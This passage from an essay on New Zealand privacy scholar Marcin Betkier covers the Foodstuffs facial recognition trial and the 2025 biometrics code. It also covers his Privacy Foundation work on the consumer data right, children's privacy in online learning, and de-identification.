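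### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs ran a formal trial in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting the same people many times, and the system deleted 99.999 per cent of them within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, of which 1,208 (about 69 per cent) were confirmed matches.

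The Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, he also found it effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) lists the main safeguards: two trained staff checked every alert, stores did not share watchlists, and only people aged 18 or over who had done something seriously harmful could be put on them. During the trial Foodstuffs also raised the score needed for a match from 90 to 92.5 per cent.

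In Scoop's *Report Confirms Facial Recognition Can Be Used Responsibly To Reduce Retail Crime*, Retail NZ, which represents retailers, welcomed the findings as opening the way for responsible use against rising crime. Webster did not go that far. The privacy consultant Daimhin Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, quoted the regulator's warning that the result was "not a green light" for other shops. Webster could not be sure that Foodstuffs had dealt with technical bias, because the software came from overseas and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. Betkier's question about minorities therefore remained open, and the main concern was for Māori and Pacific shoppers.

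Webster agreed that supermarkets need special care because they are essential. For him, this meant that the use of facial recognition had to be necessary and its risks well managed. Betkier had treated supermarkets' essential role as a reason not to make shoppers provide biometrics at all. He spoke more than a year before the trial began, so he was not judging its results.

### The biometrics code

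The Privacy Commissioner consulted on biometrics rules several times between 2023 and 2025 and issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* on 21 July 2025. It took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses and on 3 August 2026 for existing ones. An amendment in force since May 2026 reflects IPP 3A, the Act's new principle on indirect collection. Warner traces the code to the 2021 position paper and says the supermarket inquiry influenced it.

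The code has the force of law. Before collecting biometric information, an organisation must have a lawful purpose and show that the processing is effective and that no alternative with less risk would work as well. It must also adopt reasonable safeguards and have good grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate, taking into account its cultural effects on Māori. If only the organisation benefits, the benefit must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree". The organisation must give people clear and conspicuous notice before or at the time of collection, including whether they have an alternative.

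The limits on categorisation are tighter. An organisation generally may not use biometrics to infer someone's mood or to sort people by ethnicity, with exceptions for cases such as serious threats to safety. The taxi tablets would probably be unlawful in New Zealand.

This meets the authors' recommendation for a code of practice. It partly meets their call for a special category, because biometric information now has its own stricter rules, though in a code rather than in the Act. The code also covers some of what they wanted from impact assessments. Organisations must weigh proportionality and say whether people can see the assessment, but need not publish it.

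The code does not add rights to object, to erasure or to portability. It also does not create a separate biometrics commissioner, although the authors had accepted that the Privacy Commissioner might do the job. It does not provide for enforcing the Algorithm Charter or ban live recognition by the police, who can also avoid giving notice where this would prejudice law enforcement. One rule that seems relevant to the firearms photographs allows an organisation to use pictures it collected for another purpose in biometric processing only if this is necessary and proportionate. This is weaker than requiring reasonable suspicion before each search, but stricter than what the Act required in 2020.

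### Wider use in shops

Several more retailers have since adopted FRT. Bunnings, a hardware chain, was using it in 32 North Island stores by June 2026, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). In December 2026 Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, confirmed a trial at two Auckland stores. News Wire reported Woolworths' statement that incidents involving weapons in its supermarkets had risen 360 per cent in four years, but gave no underlying numbers. Woolworths said a person would always be involved before staff acted on an alert, and that it particularly wanted to avoid bias against Māori and Pacific customers.

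Betkier's advice to go to a different bar is harder to apply to groceries now that both big supermarket groups use FRT in some stores. The code covers the Woolworths trial from its first day, but an organisation can run a trial for up to six months, and extend it once for the same length, before it has to prove that the technology is effective and that nothing less intrusive would do. The requirements for safeguards, proportionality and notice apply throughout. In September 2026 the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026) said that more detailed guidance on FRT was still in preparation, but gave no release date.

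## Teaching, the Privacy Foundation and his present role

### Supervision and academic title

Betkier offers to supervise postgraduate research on a wider range of subjects than he has written about. An April 2024 copy of Victoria University of Wellington's list of master's and doctoral supervisors puts him under seven headings: comparative law, competition law, data privacy, European law, internet law, media law and the law of privacy. He is the only supervisor listed under data privacy or internet law. Moreham, who co-supervised Betkier's doctorate, is also listed under media law and the law of privacy. The list doesn't show how many students he has supervised.

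His profile on The Conversation adds tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to his interests. It overlaps with privacy law because people can sue in tort over the publication of private facts. The university lists three other academics under torts but not Betkier, so there is no sign that he supervises in that area. Neither source names any courses, and it is unclear which he has taught, at what level or when.

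His profile on The Conversation lists him as a Lecturer, the same title as in 2018. The undated profile also lists him as chair of the Privacy Foundation, so it must be later than his election on 31 August 2022. The 2024 supervision list shows he was still on the faculty but gives no titles. It is not clear whether the university has promoted him since.

### The Privacy Foundation and his roles in it

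The Privacy Foundation became an incorporated society on 15 February 2017 and launched that May. Its first chair was Marie Shroff, a former Privacy Commissioner, and her deputy was Gehan Gunasekara, a commercial law academic at the University of Auckland. In RNZ's *New group aims to voice New Zealanders' privacy concerns* (2017), Gunasekara said the Foundation would stand outside the system and advocate for people.

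The Foundation is small. According to Privacy Foundation New Zealand's *Minutes of 2021 Annual General Meeting* (2021), it had 73 personal members, five life members and one member organisation, and its fees had exceeded its costs by $1,400. Volunteers in working groups write most of its submissions to government, and the committee issues media releases. A submission is a collective document even if Betkier led the work on it. Members also publish commentaries under their own names, which do not formally represent the Foundation's position. Privacy Foundation New Zealand's *Privacy Foundation NZ Newsletter* (2021) explained this when it listed the commentary on personal information by Betkier, Mazey and Baptista.

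Betkier was on the committee by February 2020, when Privacy Foundation New Zealand's *Privacy Foundation NZ Newsletter* (2020) congratulated him on his book. He also convened the working group on the digital economy. Members elected him chair in August 2022 at a teleconference attended by thirteen people, according to minutes from Privacy Foundation New Zealand (2022). Gunasekara was stepping down after three years and said that acting as spokesperson took a lot of time. Betkier promised to try to increase the membership and "do important things worth fighting for".

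Betkier's book is about giving individuals control over their privacy. Gunasekara, by contrast, argues in *Gehan Gunasekara*, a University of Auckland profile from July 2026, that individuals have almost no power against corporations and that the law should let groups hold rights over their data together. Group rights might help when one person's disclosure harms other people, a problem that Betkier's model handles badly.

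Members re-elected Betkier at a meeting on 31 August 2023. In his report to the meeting, he said the Foundation had tried to reach a general audience with less technical discussion (Privacy Foundation New Zealand, 2023). The minutes of that meeting are the latest dated record of him as chair. By 2025, the Foundation's website gave its postal address as care of Annette Mills, a committee member and professor at the University of Canterbury, but this doesn't establish that the chair had changed.

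### The consumer data right

The first of the Foundation's larger projects clearly linked to Betkier was a submission to the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which had asked for views on how New Zealand should set up a consumer data right. Parliament later created this data-sharing right in the Customer and Product Data Act 2025. At the annual meeting in August 2021, a year before Betkier became chair, Gunasekara called the submission significant and thanked "Marcin and his working group".

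Privacy Foundation New Zealand strongly supported the right in its *Submission on discussion document* but disagreed with the ministry about the right's purpose. The ministry had presented the right mainly as a way to benefit consumers and the economy, and counted privacy among the potential concerns. The foundation wanted an individual privacy right, similar to portability under the GDPR, which would also help New Zealand keep its adequacy status.

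For this reason, the group wanted one right for the whole economy, as an extension of the Privacy Act's existing right of access. The Privacy Commissioner would enforce it, with more money and powers, whereas in Australia one agency made the rules, another handled complaints and a third set the technical standards. The group also wanted people to be able to withdraw their consent at any time and have their data erased. It asked for "practically meaningful processes of data management", a phrase close to the theme of Betkier's book, though the submission does not identify who wrote it.

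The group's most debatable request was to leave out "product data", meaning information about what businesses sell. It argued that including product data would dilute the right, and that giving people control of their own data would lead to a better exchange of market information. That seems optimistic. A household that wants a cheaper electricity plan needs the prices of other plans as well as its own usage records, and a right to those records does not make companies publish their prices in a usable form.

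Gunasekara warned in the 2021 newsletter that the right itself would let businesses obtain even more personal data. To address this, the submission proposed combining the right with accreditation of businesses, meaningful consent and erasure.

The 2025 Act created the right the Foundation had supported, but not in the form it wanted. The Act still covers product data, as its title suggests, is separate from the Privacy Act, and does not yet apply to the whole economy. The government was already considering the idea when it asked for submissions, so the Foundation can't take much credit for the Act's existence.

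### Children's privacy in online learning

During the pandemic, schools moved quickly to online teaching, and the Foundation made children's privacy its priority for 2022. Betkier led the enquiry before he became chair. In Privacy Foundation New Zealand's *Official Information Act Request* (2022), a letter dated 21 April, he asked the Ministry of Education for any contracts with six software suppliers, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. He also asked whether the ministry had assessed or audited the software for privacy, and whether students' data could leak from classroom software into the same companies' other services, such as YouTube or a search engine.

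The Ministry of Education (2022) replied in June that it had current agreements only with Google and Microsoft. It refused to release them because they were commercially sensitive, but confirmed that the companies' standard terms applied. The ministry had not done any privacy impact assessments or audited the two contracts for privacy. It received reports on how much schools used the software, but none on privacy or security. It had not looked into leaks to other services. It also did not know how many schools used each product, because school boards choose their own software.

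The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also had little information. Its *Official Information Act Request* (2022) records some enquiries about monitoring software and one complaint, from 2021, about a school that had installed such software on students' devices. The school agreed to strengthen its privacy protections after the office contacted it.

The Foundation published its findings on 24 August 2022, a week before Betkier's election as chair. He was the named author of the issues paper, with contributions from other members, so it is probably closer to his own views than the Foundation's other documents. *Privacy in online learning/teaching* (Betkier, 2022) described how the data might be misused. A company could combine a child's schoolwork with data from the child's other accounts. If a family shared one device, the company could also attribute a sibling's browsing to the child. Software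 that tracks progress might label a pupil as disruptive, and the label could last beyond school. Some suppliers promised not to use children's data for advertising in certain services, but this did not rule out other commercial uses or advertising in their "additional services".

In its next *Privacy Foundation Newsletter*, Privacy Foundation New Zealand narrowed a long list of concerns to two problems. The first was that nobody with enough power or expertise was responsible for checking the software. School boards were legally responsible, but they could not negotiate with Google or judge how its systems worked. The Foundation proposed a national policy with clear privacy standards and duties, and active checks that suppliers met them, especially for software that the ministry itself bought.

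The second problem was what the platforms did with the data. The Foundation wanted them to be open about this and to declare that they would not use children's data for their commercial interests. It wanted to exclude advertising, marketing, profiling and big data analytics. It's not clear how excluding profiling would apply to software that analyses a pupil's mistakes to choose the next exercise, which is a kind of profiling but may also be good teaching.

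In his book, Betkier wanted adults to manage their data continuously with expert help. In the issues paper, he argued that children cannot understand the terms and have no real choice about accepting them, and concluded, "This is not consent." He therefore wanted the government to make suppliers to schools build in privacy-preserving settings from the start. This approach relies much less on individual choice and is closer to what he later said about supermarkets.

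The evidence is stronger for the first problem than for the second. The ministry's own reply showed that it had not checked the software for privacy. The concern about commercial use came from a preliminary reading of suppliers' terms, and the Foundation had not shown that any company had misused a New Zealand pupil's data. Betkier acknowledged in the paper that further investigation might show some of the issues did not exist. In the accompanying media release, Privacy Foundation New Zealand's *Children Deserve Privacy Learning Online* (2022), he said more bluntly that the Foundation had found "no sufficient protections" against commercial use.

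The strongest evidence of actual data sharing came from a Human Rights Watch investigation that covered 49 countries, but not New Zealand. The investigation, cited in RNZ's *Report highlights children's data vulnerability to big tech* (2022), found 145 educational products making children's data available to 196 third parties, mostly advertising technology companies.

The ministry told RNZ that it had analysed Google and Microsoft against its internal privacy and procurement policies. This is hard to reconcile with its June reply, in which it said it had done no "privacy analysis" of the suppliers. Stuart Wakefield, the ministry's chief digital officer, who had also signed the June reply, told RNZ that the ministry relied on the companies' independently audited privacy certifications and that schools could do their own impact assessments. The Foundation had criticised this arrangement. In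 September, RNZ (2022) reported that the Foundation wanted the government to intervene.

It is difficult to show that the campaign changed policy. The ministry joined an Australian programme that assesses the security and privacy of school software, but it did so in late 2021, before Betkier sent his request. The Privacy Commissioner opened a consultation on children's privacy in September 2023, according to Scoop's *Privacy Commissioner Opens Consultation On The Children And Young People’s Privacy Project*. His office had told Betkier in June 2022 that it was already starting policy work on the subject, so that project also predates the issues paper.

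Others in the Foundation continued the work. In November 2023, its children's privacy group sent the regulator *Comments provided to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (Privacy Foundation New Zealand, 2023), which mentioned the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence for children. This was the group's position, not a personal statement by Betkier. In *Data Privacy*, a webinar for the regulator's Privacy Week, Mills and Hawkins (2024) still counted educational software among the challenges.

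*Collecting information* (2026), part of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guidance for education, has since given schools more specific advice on online forms, student management systems and apps for communicating with parents. This partly fills the gap in guidance that Betkier described, but it does not provide the independent checking of software that he wanted.

### Guidelines on de-identification

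After he became chair, Betkier's digital economy group took up another practical problem, de-identification, which means removing the details that link data to a person. Deleting names is often not enough. A clinic might publish records without names but with birth dates and suburbs, and a neighbour who knew a patient's birth date could identify that patient's record.

The Privacy Act does not specify how much a small business must remove from its records to de-identify them. A business that does this badly may treat the records as free to share when they are still personal information. Betkier's first newsletter as chair reported that his group was drafting a paper in favour of de-identification guidelines, which the Privacy Commissioner could issue. The group thought guidelines would reduce the risk to individuals and let small and medium-sized organisations make better use of data. It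 is unclear whether the group finished the paper or the Commissioner acted on the idea.

Guidelines would not stop companies from singling out people they cannot name, the problem Betkier, Mazey and Baptista had discussed in their commentary. An advertiser could still show a higher price to whoever is using a particular phone.
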